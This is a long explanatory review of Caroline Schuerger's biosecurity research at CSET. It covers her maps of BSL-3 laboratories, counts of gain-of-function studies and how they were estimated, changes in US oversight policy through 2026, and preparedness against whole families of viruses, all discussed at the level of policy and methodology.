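# Caroline Schuerger's research on biotechnology, biosecurity and AI in the life sciences

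## Who Caroline Schuerger is and how her research works

Caroline Schuerger is a molecular biologist who worked on biotechnology policy from 2021 to 2023 as a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. She has bachelor's degrees in biology and chemistry from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and a doctorate in molecular medicine from a programme run through Case Western Reserve University and the Cleveland Clinic's medical college. In 2020 she held a Christine Mirzayan fellowship, a science policy post at the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. CSET's profile of her, *Caroline Schuerger*, now lists her among the center's alumni. *Dr. Caroline Schuerger*, a profile by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, lists her as a former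 member of its BioTech Task Force.

Schuerger worked at CSET after the outbreak of Covid-19, when American policymakers were debating how far to restrict risky experiments on pathogens. They had little data, and nobody had a complete list of the laboratories equipped for such work. Schuerger and her colleagues mostly responded by counting published experiments, laboratories, approved medicines and government policies. She co-wrote nearly all of this work, so she shares its views with her co-authors.

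### Terms

The bioeconomy is the part of the economy based on biological research, data and manufacturing. A 2022 US statute, quoted in *Protecting U.S. Genomic Data after the CHIPS Plus Science Act*, defines it as activity driven by life sciences research and made possible by engineering and computing. The definition is broad enough to include a vaccine plant, a gene-sequencing company and a developer of drought-resistant maize.

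Biosafety is protection against accidents with dangerous organisms, and biosecurity is protection against their theft or deliberate misuse. The glossary of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2025) also includes information and technology under biosecurity. A paper that explains how to make a virus spread more easily can therefore be a biosecurity problem even if the virus itself is secure.

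Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL), each a set of precautions for containing organisms. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention specifies these levels, according to LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level*. BSL-1, the lowest, is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. BSL-2 is for moderately hazardous agents, such as salmonella. BSL-3 is for agents that may spread through the air and cause serious or lethal infection, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and air in these laboratories must flow inward from the corridor. BSL-4 is for life-threatening agents with no available vaccine or treatment. According to OODA Loop's *The Future of Biosafety and the Global Gain-of-Function Research Ecosystem* (2023), BSL-4 laboratories have all the BSL-3 features and also occupy an isolated zone or a separate building.

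In Schuerger's reports, gain-of-function (GOF) research increases a pathogen's ability to cause disease, for example by making it more virulent or transmissible. Loss-of-function (LOF) research weakens a pathogen, often to make a vaccine or to learn what a gene does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, geneticists use "gain of function" much more broadly, for any mutation that gives any organism a new or enhanced trait, and most such mutations have nothing to do with infectious disease.

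### Publications

- August 2022: *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications*, with Sara Abdulla and Anna Puglisi.
- January 2023: comment to the US government on its National Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Initiative, with Steph Batalis and Vikram Venkatram, for CSET.
- April 2023: report on preparedness for families of viruses that could cause a pandemic, with Batalis, Katherine Quinn, Amesh Adalja and Puglisi, for CSET.
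- June 2023: article on language models in drug discovery, genetics and precision medicine, with Batalis and Venkatram.
- August 2023: *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, with Batalis, Quinn, Ronnie Kinoshita, Owen Daniels and Puglisi.
- September 2023: opinion article in *Think Global Health* on the American debate over gain-of-function research, with Batalis.
- May 2024: *China and Medical AI*, with Venkatram and Quinn.
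- December 2024: *The Importance of Genomic Data for China's Global Health Ambitions*, with Puglisi, in Nadège Rolland's *Under the Microscope* (2024), a volume from the National Bureau of Asian Research.

The last two appeared after she had left CSET. Puglisi, her co-author on four of the eight, directed CSET's biotechnology programme. The gain-of-function report drew the most notice at the time. *Nature* covered it, and the headline, reproduced in CSET's *First global survey reveals who is doing 'gain of function' research* (2023), called it the first global survey of its kind. The Atlantic Council (2026), writing on China's rules for health data, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), in a comment to the National Institutes of Health, still cite *China and Medical AI*.

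### The biodefence testimony

Before any of these publications, Schuerger described the programme behind the first and fifth of them in testimony to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The Commission is a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, founded in 2014, according to the Atlantic Council's *About the Commission*. It is not a committee of Congress. She spoke at its hearing on current and future challenges to national biodefence, which the Commission's notice, *The Biological Threat Expanse* (2022), dates to 22 March 2022.

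In the text CSET published, she named three risks. The first was that gain-of-function work, and "dual-use research of concern" more widely (legitimate research that someone could turn to harm), might lead to catastrophe by accident or by intent. She wanted to know more about how much of this research was under way worldwide before anyone decided how to regulate it. She also mentioned pathogens of livestock and crops, which can disrupt food supplies without infecting people. She described Covid-19, like SARS and MERS, as a disease that had jumped from animals to people. Her later work is less definite about this, and the gain-of-function report of August 2023 refers to the pandemic's "debated origins".

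Her second topic was supply chains. Early in the pandemic, American laboratories ran short of gloves, pipette tips and bleach, as well as specialised goods such as DNA extraction kits and research animals. Her statement that laboratories could do no research at all during that period goes too far, since some of them were developing Covid-19 vaccines. But she is right that a shortage of cheap plastic goods can stop an expensive experiment, and policy discussions that focus on advanced technology tend to miss this.

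Her third concern was oversight. High-containment work needs proper equipment and training, and countries cannot cooperate on safety without knowing what work is under way. She asked the Commission to consider each laboratory's purpose, because some study pathogens while others only diagnose patients or serve as reference laboratories. Counting them together would make a country with many tuberculosis clinics appear to have a large programme of risky experiments.

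She then told the Commission that China was pursuing biotechnology much as it had pursued 5G telecommunications, with a long-term strategy and long-term state investment. Its declared aim was to move from "biotech power" to "biotech superpower". She said it was working towards this through large scientific facilities, favoured companies, recruitment of overseas experts, foreign collaborations, and clusters that put universities, state institutes and firms in one place. China had also built the world's largest DNA sequencing capacity, she said, and it gathered genomic data abroad while banning the export of its own. She added that a Chinese plan for "military and civil fusion" called for exchange between military and civilian work in biotechnology and brain science, and that the People's Liberation Army had been involved with the sequencing company BGI, whose business in Europe collected genetic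 data from pregnant women.

Her most distinctive idea was "ethical asymmetries": countries regulate biology differently, so research forbidden in one can go ahead in another. She expected this to affect how fast each country adopts a technology, draw biotechnology companies out of the United States, and make misuse more likely. Her examples were China's looser rules on human embryos, its large-scale breeding of monkeys for research, and its use of genetics for surveillance. She said that the United States has marmoset colonies too, and that China's advantage in primate research comes from American regulation and cost.

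The idea combines two worries that call for different remedies: that companies will leave, and that dangerous work will be done abroad. A government can loosen its own rules to keep companies, but doing so does nothing to reduce dangerous work abroad and may add more of it at home. Schuerger proposed transparency, reciprocity and discussion of global norms without choosing which worry to address. She also cited the scandal over the first gene-edited babies as support, but a Chinese court sent the scientist responsible, He Jiankui, to prison for three years. The case is therefore better evidence of poor supervision beforehand than of a state willing to let such work continue. Rolland later used the phrase in the foreword to the 2024 volume.

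To deal with risky research, Schuerger proposed first mapping all of it. Analysts would establish which kinds of gain-of-function work existed, who did it, where, and how the pattern was changing, which she called "the haystack". Experts could then look for departures from that pattern, "the needle", using only public sources. CSET was already developing three tools: a classifier to pick gain-of-function studies out of the scientific literature, further signals of dual-use research, and a way to identify BSL-3 laboratories worldwide. The laboratory map came out five months after the hearing and the gain-of-function map a year after that.

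A map of journal articles can't directly identify someone who builds a weapon in secret, because that person won't publish the results. It is more likely to reveal open research that regulators have overlooked, or a group that used to publish on a dangerous pathogen and has stopped. That information is useful, but a biodefence commission worries most about deliberate misuse, which the map is less likely to reveal.

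### From a category to a count

The maps share a procedure. Schuerger and her coauthors define a category, search public records for whatever fits it, have subject experts check the results, count what is left, and draw conclusions for policy. *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications* (Schuerger, Abdulla and Puglisi, 2022) is the simplest example. It used a computer search of about two million English-language articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, to find variants of "BSL-3" and "biosafety level 3" in the titles, abstracts and full texts. The team then identified the institution whose laboratory had done the work in each matching article, read the paper's methods to confirm that the researchers had used a BSL-3 laboratory, and placed the institutions on a map. The category in the gain-of-function report was too complicated for a simple text search,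 so the team combined machine learning with review by subject experts.

Schuerger and her co-authors write that their laboratory search favoured precision over recall. Precision is the share of a search's hits that are right. Recall is the share of all the right items that the search finds. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 papers, of which 200 describe BSL-3 work. A strict search returns 100 papers, 95 of them correct. Its precision is 95 out of 100, or 95 per cent, and its recall is 95 out of 200, or 47.5 per cent. A looser search returns 400 papers, of which 180 are correct, so precision drops to 45 per cent while recall rises to 90. Anyone who simply reported the number of hits would be wrong both times, by half in the first case and by double in the second. Anyone who knew both measures could recover the truth, because the real total equals hits × precision ÷ recall:

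100 × 0.95 ÷ 0.475 = 200, and 400 × 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 200.

Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because a researcher can estimate precision by reading the hits but has to find what the search missed to estimate recall. In the strict search above, the 105 missing papers are scattered among 9,900 rejected ones, so she could expect to find only about two if she read 200 of the rejects at random. A team that checks its hits carefully but cannot say what it missed has produced a minimum count, and the laboratory map is best read as one. The authors note that it leaves out laboratories that do not publish, that publish only in other languages or outside PubMed Central, or that do not mention their containment level.

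The search may have one more gap. One of its two patterns, as printed, requires a space or a hyphen between "bio" and "safety". It would match "biological safety level" but miss "biosafety level", the usual spelling. The second pattern, which matches "BSL-3" with or without the hyphen, would catch most of those papers, since scientists who spell the term out generally abbreviate it as well. The footnote may simply contain a misprint. If not, the search needlessly missed some papers.

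The definition of gain of function can change a count much more than the search pattern does. In a 2026 review, Signature Science's *Discerning Dangerous Gain of Function*, Gene Godbold and colleagues began with nearly 20,100 PubMed papers that use the words "gain of function" in the title or abstract. After successive checks by machine and by people, 145 appeared dangerous. Only 15 described experiments that meet the US government's criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a commentary on the review. Fewer than one in a thousand of the papers found by searching for the phrase therefore described such experiments. The search also misses most dangerous work because, according to the commentary, that work isn't usually called gain of function. Schuerger's team counted about 7,000 papers on work that strengthens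 or weakens pathogens, whether or not it was called gain of function. These totals measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but a legislator who hears only "thousands of gain-of-function studies" could easily take it for a count of the dangerous ones.

Some policy conclusions need more accurate counts than others. According to CSET's summary of the gain-of-function report, 21 per cent of the papers used serial passage, an old technique in which scientists grow a pathogen in one host or cell culture after another and let mutations build up. The authors conclude that rules on gene-editing tools would not cover such experiments, which would hold even if the true share were 10 or 40 per cent. Comparisons between countries are more sensitive to errors in the count. If two countries have 100 BSL-3 institutions each, and the search finds 80 per cent of them in one and 20 per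 cent in the other, the map will show a fourfold lead that does not exist. Schuerger and colleagues suspected a similar distortion in their own results, and attributed the high American count mainly to federal grant rules, which require scientists to publish their findings and often to describe their methods in detail.

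## Gain-of-function research: how much there is and how to regulate it

In March 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, proposed wider oversight of experiments that might produce a pandemic pathogen. Florida banned gain-of-function research that May, and Congress considered cutting federal money for some of it. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues wrote *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023) to show lawmakers how much of this work existed and what a new rule would affect. They also counted loss-of-function research, because scientists use the same techniques to weaken pathogens as to strengthen them.

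### How the team counted

The team adapted its definition from the NSABB. A paper qualified if its experiments raised or lowered any of five things: how fast a pathogen multiplies, how ill it makes its host, how it spreads and what it can infect, how well it evades immunity, and how well it resists drugs, vaccines or diagnostic tests. A shorter version in the report's main text leaves out immunity and resistance. The choice of version could change the count a great deal, because 47 of the 86 experimental papers that looked dangerous in the Signature Science review were about resistance to antimicrobial drugs. Schuerger's team evidently used the longer version, since one of its examples of gain of function is a herpes virus that became resistant to an antiviral.

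The papers came from PubMed, a database of about 37 million biomedical citations and abstracts. The team kept those that dated from 2000 or later, reported experiments, had a title and an abstract, and had subject tags for both an animal and a virus, other pathogen or infection. That left 159,227 candidates, which were too many to read.

Experts then wrote 201 labelling rules, each a rough guess about what a paper contained. For example, the word "recombinant" counted towards gain or loss of function, and "human trial" counted against it. Software combined the guesses into a provisional label for each paper, and a neural network learned from those labels to classify papers. With this method, called weak supervision, experts don't have to label thousands of training examples by hand. The report puts the number of provisionally labelled documents at more than 900,000, which is consistent with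 the 159,227 candidates only if the training drew on a wider pool.

CSET's experts used a sample of 200 documents to estimate the classifier's recall, the share of relevant papers it found, at 0.80. They used another 1,000 to estimate its precision at 0.58, so about 42 of every 100 papers it flagged were not relevant. The recall estimate is less certain. If half of the 200 documents were relevant, it could easily be off by eight percentage points either way. It also covers only the classifier, so it probably doesn't account for relevant papers that the subject tags had already excluded. When the experts separately labelled the same 50 documents, they agreed well, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

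### Does 7,000 mean 7,000?

The report's main figure is about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022, but it describes this figure in two ways. In the methods section, it is the number of papers the classifier "surfaced" as likely to qualify, while in the results it is an estimate of how many papers on PubMed do qualify. These descriptions can't both be true, because the classifier's precision was 0.58.

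If 7,000 is the number of papers the classifier flagged, then 58 per cent of them, or 4,060, are relevant. Those are 80 per cent of all the relevant papers, so the true total is 4,060 ÷ 0.80 = 5,075. If the team had already corrected for both kinds of error, the classifier must have flagged about 9,655 papers (7,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.58). In its short summary of the report, CSET says that the 7,000 papers "employ" such research, which favours the corrected reading but doesn't settle it. A reasonable estimate of the total is somewhere between 5,000 and 7,000. For most policy purposes the difference hardly matters, since either figure shows that the techniques are common.

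The percentages are more reliable, because experts read 488 papers to produce them. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error is about four points, so the true figure for a reported 21 per cent is probably between roughly 17 and 25 per cent.

### What the papers contained

Researchers at American institutions contributed to 53 per cent of the papers and researchers at Chinese institutions to 21 per cent. Some papers count for both countries, and Americans collaborated with Chinese researchers more often than with those of any other foreign country. The figures cover only English-language publications, so China's actual share of the research may be higher.

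About 29 per cent of the papers reported both gain and loss of function. The shares for papers with only one of the two follow from the report's other figures. Call them *g* for gain only and *l* for loss only. The report gives the rate of vaccine work and of serial passage for each group and for all papers together, which yields two equations:

0.13*g* + 0.15 × 0.29 + 0.35*l* = 0.24

0.42*g* + 0.22 × 0.29 + 0.10*l* = 0.21

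The solution is *g* ≈ 0.24 and *l* ≈ 0.47. These shares and the 29 per cent that did both add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that the 488 papers were ones the experts had confirmed, not raw hits.

| Result of the experiments | Share of papers | Tied to vaccines | Used serial passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of function only | about 24% (derived) | 13% | 42% |
| Both | 29% | 15% | 22% |
| Loss of function only | about 47% (derived) | 35% | 10% |
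| All papers | 100% | 24% | 21% |

Only about half of the papers involved any gain of function, or roughly 2,700 to 3,700 papers over more than two decades. Citing "7,000 gain-of-function studies" therefore roughly doubles the number. The report's statement that loss-of-function studies are nearly twice as common as gain-of-function studies is true of papers that involved only one of the two. When papers that involved both are included in each total, the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1.

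Nearly a third of the papers dealt with bacteria, and the most common viruses included influenza, herpes and coronaviruses. Mice appeared in 49 per cent of the papers, pigs in about 4 per cent and non-human primates in about 3 per cent. The team singled out the pigs and primates because they can share infections with people.

The experts also looked up the biosafety level (BSL) that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends for each pathogen. BSL-1 pathogens accounted for 1 per cent of papers, BSL-2 for 58 per cent, an intermediate "BSL-2+" group for 10 per cent, BSL-3 for 25 per cent and BSL-4 for less than 1 per cent. The team could not assign a level to the rest. It also could not confirm that the researchers had worked at the recommended level.

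Nature's *Who is doing ‘gain of function’ research on pathogens*, a newsletter summary of the journal's article, said that only a small fraction of the studies involved agents that require the strictest precautions. That is correct for BSL-4, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because a quarter of the papers fell under BSL-3, the level for airborne and potentially lethal agents, and a pandemic pathogen could well be one of those. The newsletter also presented the danger of over-regulation as a finding of the report, but this was a judgement, since the team counted papers and did not measure how any rule had affected vaccine research.

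Alongside the count, CSET ran a survey in autumn 2022, asking researchers who had published relevant papers and other specialists how they defined gain-of-function research and what they thought of it. It received 14 responses, five of them incomplete. The response rate was 4.05 per cent, which implies about 346 invitations. Several respondents complained that the term was vague and had been invented by people outside the field. One gave drought-tolerant plants as an example of gain of function. CSET inferred that researchers may avoid speaking publicly for fear of losing funding. That may well be true, but 14 people who chose to answer can't show how common the fear is.

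### Five reasons for caution

Schuerger and colleagues gave five reasons why gain-of-function research would be hard to regulate: it serves public health, it is intertwined with loss-of-function work, its results are often unpredictable, some of it needs no gene editing, and its risks vary widely.

The public health argument is weaker than it appears from the headline figure for vaccines. Judging by the table, roughly seven in ten of the vaccine papers involved only loss of function, so a rule that applied only to strengthened pathogens would not affect most of that work. It could still obstruct other useful research, such as adapting a virus to mice so that scientists can test a drug against it.

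Whether a government can regulate gain of function separately from loss of function depends on how it writes the rule. The CSET report's summary warns that restrictions on gain of function "will also restrict" loss of function. The fuller discussion says only that they may, if the rules apply to methods, techniques or resources. The fuller discussion is right, because a rule about outcomes could distinguish a weakened virus from a strengthened one. But scientists often need both kinds of experiment to answer a single question. Removing a gene shows whether a microbe needs it, and adding the gene elsewhere shows what the gene can do by itself. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023) argue in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* that the two complement each other. Imperiale had also reviewed the CSET report, so this support isn't wholly independent.

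Unpredictability counts against rules that depend on scientists' forecasts, because researchers won't submit an experiment for review if they don't expect it to strengthen a pathogen. A critic could argue instead that not knowing whether an experiment will make a dangerous virus worse is a reason not to run it. Unpredictability also favours requiring researchers to stop and report surprising results, since this doesn't depend on a forecast.

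The serial passage figure shows that controls on gene editing or DNA synthesis would be incomplete, but they could still help. Someone who wants to passage a pathogen must first have it, and synthesis is one way to obtain it. Most of the papers also used methods other than serial passage. The United States has since introduced controls on synthesis. Under guidance that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in November 2026, federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA from compliant suppliers by July 2027. The guidance is listed in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes. The policy applies only to federally funded science, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* points out, and this is a larger gap than its failure to cover serial passage.

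In a September 2023 article for Think Global Health, Batalis and Schuerger opposed a single rule for all gain-of-function research because its risks vary. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the most dangerous pathogens and on animals that could infect their handlers. They asked for clear definitions, because scientists could not always tell whether existing policies covered their work. They also wanted money and training for the staff who oversee laboratory safety. They argued that some risky research should continue under safeguards, since people would be "far less safe" without it.

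This is sensible advice, but the article leaves open the hardest decision, which is what experiments, if any, are too dangerous to allow. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that altering a harmless laboratory bacterium differs from making bird flu more contagious, but they disagree about whether anyone should do the latter.

### The case for tighter limits

A count of papers does not measure risk. Suppose that 6,990 of 7,000 studies each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing one laboratory worker, and that the other ten each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of starting a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is less than a hundredth of one death for the 6,990 and a thousand deaths for the ten. These numbers are invented, but they show why critics are not reassured to hear that most gain-of-function research is safe. The two experiments that set off the modern dispute,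 which made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, belong to a category that makes up only 2 per cent of the CSET papers.

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, adds that creating an especially dangerous pathogen risks an accident even if nobody means harm. Vetting staff therefore doesn't remove the risk.

Critics also doubt the benefits. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and one of the best-known advocates of stricter rules, noticed that a drug-resistant flu virus that had spread around the world carried a mutation that had crippled a common flu strain in the laboratory, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). If a mutation's effects differ this much between strains, laboratory experiments may be poor predictors of the next pandemic. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) reports that Lipsitch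 would allow the technique on highly pathogenic strains only in narrow circumstances, though he does not reject it in general.

Others object to who makes the decision. In *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, Redfield and Moffit (2026) propose moving final approval of risky grants from NIH to an independent commission. They argue that an agency that wants a project to succeed is badly placed to judge whether it should happen. This argument doesn't depend on how many experiments there are.

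Schuerger and her co-authors did not answer these arguments point by point. Judging by their writing, they would probably accept that a few experiments carry most of the danger, but say that rules should therefore be narrow, because a broad rule would burden thousands of ordinary studies in order to catch a handful of dangerous ones. They might cite *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023), which reported that a workshop of scientists with varied opinions found such research to be a very small fraction of biology.

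That reply is a good argument against banning the whole category, but not against banning only the extreme experiments, which are so few that a ban would stop little research. Legislators can use the count to estimate how much ordinary research a loosely worded law might catch. Counting more papers won't help them judge whether the benefits of the extreme experiments justify the danger.

### What the United States did next

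When the report came out, American oversight relied mainly on a list of 15 agents and a separate review of "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Schuerger and colleagues criticised the review for defining these pathogens as "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent, terms that two scientists could interpret differently.

A federal policy issued in May 2024 was closer to their advice. According to Signature Science, it had two tiers. The first covered research on more than 100 pathogens and toxins if researchers could reasonably expect any of nine outcomes. The second covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Its definition of these pathogens dropped the word "highly" and required both wide, uncontrollable spread and moderate to severe disease. The two tiers separated ordinary risks from exceptional ones, although "moderate" was still open to interpretation.

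The 2024 policy had little time to work. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", and two days later NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the order superseded the agency's implementation of the policy. NIH also stopped accepting applications for such research. In June it said it would end support for projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspend the others, according to a notice that the University of Maine quotes. NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language feature. Scientists objected that tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, is an odd main target for a policy about catastrophic outbreaks.

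The U.S. Government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, among them greater harm, easier spread, resistance to treatment and a changed host range. An independent body must review any project that might meet this definition before an agency can fund it. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals meet it, and if they violate the policy, they or their institutions can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

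The policy replaces lists of pathogens with a judgement about risk, which in principle suits Batalis and Schuerger's view that risk depends on the details of an experiment. But the second condition can decide whether work is banned. In their example, researchers adapt flu to infect mice for drug testing. This changes the virus's host range, which satisfies the first condition, so a ban depends entirely on whether someone thinks the work "could" harm society. The policy is also unclear because it permits "potential" dangerous research after review, yet defines the required safety plan as not a plan for allowing such research.

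Lipsitch told Huxiu's source that the rules could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins who had reviewed the CSET report, expects them to scare scientists away from infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Batalis and Schuerger made a similar complaint about the older rules, saying that researchers can't tell in advance what the policy covers.

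The new policy handles unpredictable results better than its predecessors. Scientists must keep reassessing their work, and if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A government group will monitor developments that combine AI and biology.

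The policy departs most clearly from Batalis and Schuerger's advice on the riskiest experiments. They wanted some of these to continue under safeguards, but the NIH director said that some research is too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The binding rules also leave out much of the private sector, a gap that the CSET report had noted in the earlier rules. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report relevant projects that they fund from other sources. The policy strongly encourages companies with no federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future federal funding and contracts. A wider ban would need an act of Congress.

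Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once the guidance and the review system are in place. In late November, about a year and a half after the executive order, Harvard Medical School still listed NIH's guidance as pending and the flagged projects as paused.

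## High-containment laboratories and medicines for the next pandemic

A government that wants to restrict dangerous experiments has to know which laboratories can carry them out. When Schuerger, Abdulla and Puglisi published their map of BSL-3 laboratories in August 2022, nobody had a full list, because no law required one. American laboratories must register with the Select Agent Program if they work on pathogens from a federal list, but that list leaves out some pathogens that call for BSL-3 precautions. An NIH policy covers experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) at institutions that receive federal money. A laboratory that studies an unlisted pathogen by other methods can fall outside both sets of rules. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes guidance on biosafety, but as Schuerger and colleagues point out, no international body monitors or regulates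 the laboratories.

### Where the BSL-3 laboratories are

Earlier investigators had mostly surveyed institutions they already knew about, whereas CSET's text search of articles from 2006 to 2021 could also find unfamiliar ones. The team found 148 institutions with BSL-3 laboratories in the United States, 69 in China, 18 in India, and 17 each in Germany and Spain. There were 58 locations, 23 of which had a single institution. The appendix table adds up to 431 institutions but omits the four that the text reports in Russia, which bring the total to 435. The team writes that the majority of the institutions are in the United States and China, but the two countries have 217 of the 435, just under half.

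The American institutions included federal research centres, universities and companies, while most of the Chinese ones were State Key Laboratories, military hospitals, or universities with close ties to the central government. Schuerger and colleagues attribute this contrast to the United States having a decentralised research system and China a centralised one. That explanation is plausible, but an English-language search would exaggerate the contrast if China's elite state institutions publish in English more often than its companies and provincial laboratories do. The researchers said they were already working on a follow-up study of institutions that publish in Chinese.

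The British figure is the clearest sign that the search missed many institutions. It found only five in the United Kingdom, fewer than in Belgium and less than a third of the number in Spain, although Britain has one of the world's largest biomedical research sectors and its scientists publish in English. This is probably because the search terms didn't include "containment level 3", the usual British name for this level. They also left out the usual Australian name, "physical containment level 3", and the search found just three institutions in Australia. Regulators therefore shouldn't use the map to rank countries.

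Laboratories that diagnose patients are also mostly missing from the count because they seldom publish. The paper mentions BSL-3 reference laboratories in Kyrgyzstan and Ethiopia, but neither country appears in its count. One advantage of this omission is that it roughly separates research laboratories from diagnostic ones, a distinction Schuerger had asked the biodefence commission to make.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had counted more than 1,300 BSL-3 laboratories registered with the Select Agent Program. This is consistent with CSET's count of 148 institutions, because one university can house many laboratories and several laboratories can share one containment facility. The two counts also cover different groups, since some registered laboratories never publish and some published research comes from laboratories whose pathogens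 don't require registration, so dividing 1,300 by 148 doesn't give the number of laboratories per institution.

A larger and more recent inventory, published in the *Journal of Public Health*, identified 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, according to *Over 100 ‘BSL-4’ Bioweapons Labs Now Operate Worldwide, with More Under Construction* (2025), a blog summary with an alarmist title. The number of countries is the fairest comparison with CSET's map because it is the same whether one counts laboratories or institutions. CSET's 58 locations are about 39 per cent of 149. New construction since 2021 may explain part of the gap, but hardly most of it.

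The newer study has uncertainties too. It counted more than 100 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries. Two years earlier, Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz's Global BioLabs project had counted 51 in 27 countries, according to Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023). The two teams probably counted different things. At first, Global BioLabs left out BSL-4 laboratories that handle only animal pathogens, according to Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19’s origins, experts say it’s time to tighten up biosecurity*. Lentzos called BSL-4 laboratories "the very tip of the iceberg", and the project's team wanted to map BSL-3 laboratories next.

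### Why prepare for families of viruses

In *Viral Families and Disease X*, an April 2023 paper on medicines for future pandemics, Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues argued that the United States should prepare for whole families of related viruses. "Disease X" is a placeholder name for an illness that nobody has yet identified. Scientists can't predict which virus will cause it, but they can reasonably guess the virus's family, and work on one virus often helps against its relatives. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, for example, American doctors could use tecovirimat, a drug developed for smallpox. Decades of research on coronaviruses and mRNA also helped researchers design the Covid-19 vaccines quickly.

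The approach has limits because viruses in one family can differ a great deal. Flu vaccines need updating every year even though scientists have studied influenza for generations. Mandeep Singh Dhingra is a research director at the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. In an interview that CEPI published, he acknowledges that virus families are diverse and says CEPI therefore concentrates on work that could help against several pathogens.

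The team began with assessments by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where co-author Amesh Adalja works, and selected seven families containing viruses that spread through the respiratory system. They then considered whether the viruses had RNA genomes, which generally mutate faster than DNA genomes, and whether they could jump from animals to people, who may have no immunity to them.

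In Schuerger and colleagues' table, only the families of the coronaviruses, influenza, and measles have all three characteristics, although the text says that all seven families do. Adenoviruses and poxviruses have DNA genomes, and the researchers list no confirmed animal-to-human transmission for the families of polio and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). In practice, they chose families by respiratory spread. This is a defensible rule for finding the next fast-moving pandemic, though it would have excluded HIV, which has killed tens of millions of people. Schuerger and colleagues say they did not assess how the families compare in risk.

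### How the team measured preparedness

The team compiled a list of virus names and keywords for each family and used it to search three kinds of record. They searched for research in a collection of publication databases that included Chinese-language sources, and for clinical trials in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They limited both searches to 2000–2019 because the surge of work on Covid-19 would have dominated the results.

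For approved products, they searched the section of US drug labels that states what a medicine is for, then read the labels to remove false matches. A search for "influenza", for instance, also returned treatments for the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*. To find where companies made each product, they checked labels, package inserts and approval documents, and sometimes called customer service lines.

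The seven families accounted for 14 per cent of virus papers and 20 per cent of virus trials. The annual number of papers on them levelled off while virus research as a whole grew. Papers and trials on the family that includes influenza rose sharply after the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. After the SARS outbreak of 2002–2004, coronavirus papers increased but trials did not.

These trends support the paper's criticism that research follows outbreaks. The percentages are harder to interpret, because nobody has established what the right share would be. HIV and hepatitis B, which are outside the seven families, kill large numbers of people every year. The 20 per cent figure also overstates pandemic preparation. Polio's family had the most trials in every year but one, and more than two-thirds of that family's trials concerned hepatitis A, which spreads mainly through contaminated food and water.

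### The 43 approved products

By November 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 43 medical countermeasures for the seven families, though several of these products do nearly the same job.

| Family | Approved products | Examples of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoviridae (adenoviruses) | One vaccine, for military use only | Most adenovirus types |
| Coronaviridae (coronaviruses) | Two vaccines and two drugs, all for Covid-19 | SARS, MERS |
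| Orthomyxoviridae (influenza) | Nine seasonal vaccines, plus H5N1 vaccines and flu drugs | Other animal strains of pandemic concern |
| Paramyxoviridae (measles, mumps) | Measles and mumps vaccines, measles antibodies | Nipah, Hendra |
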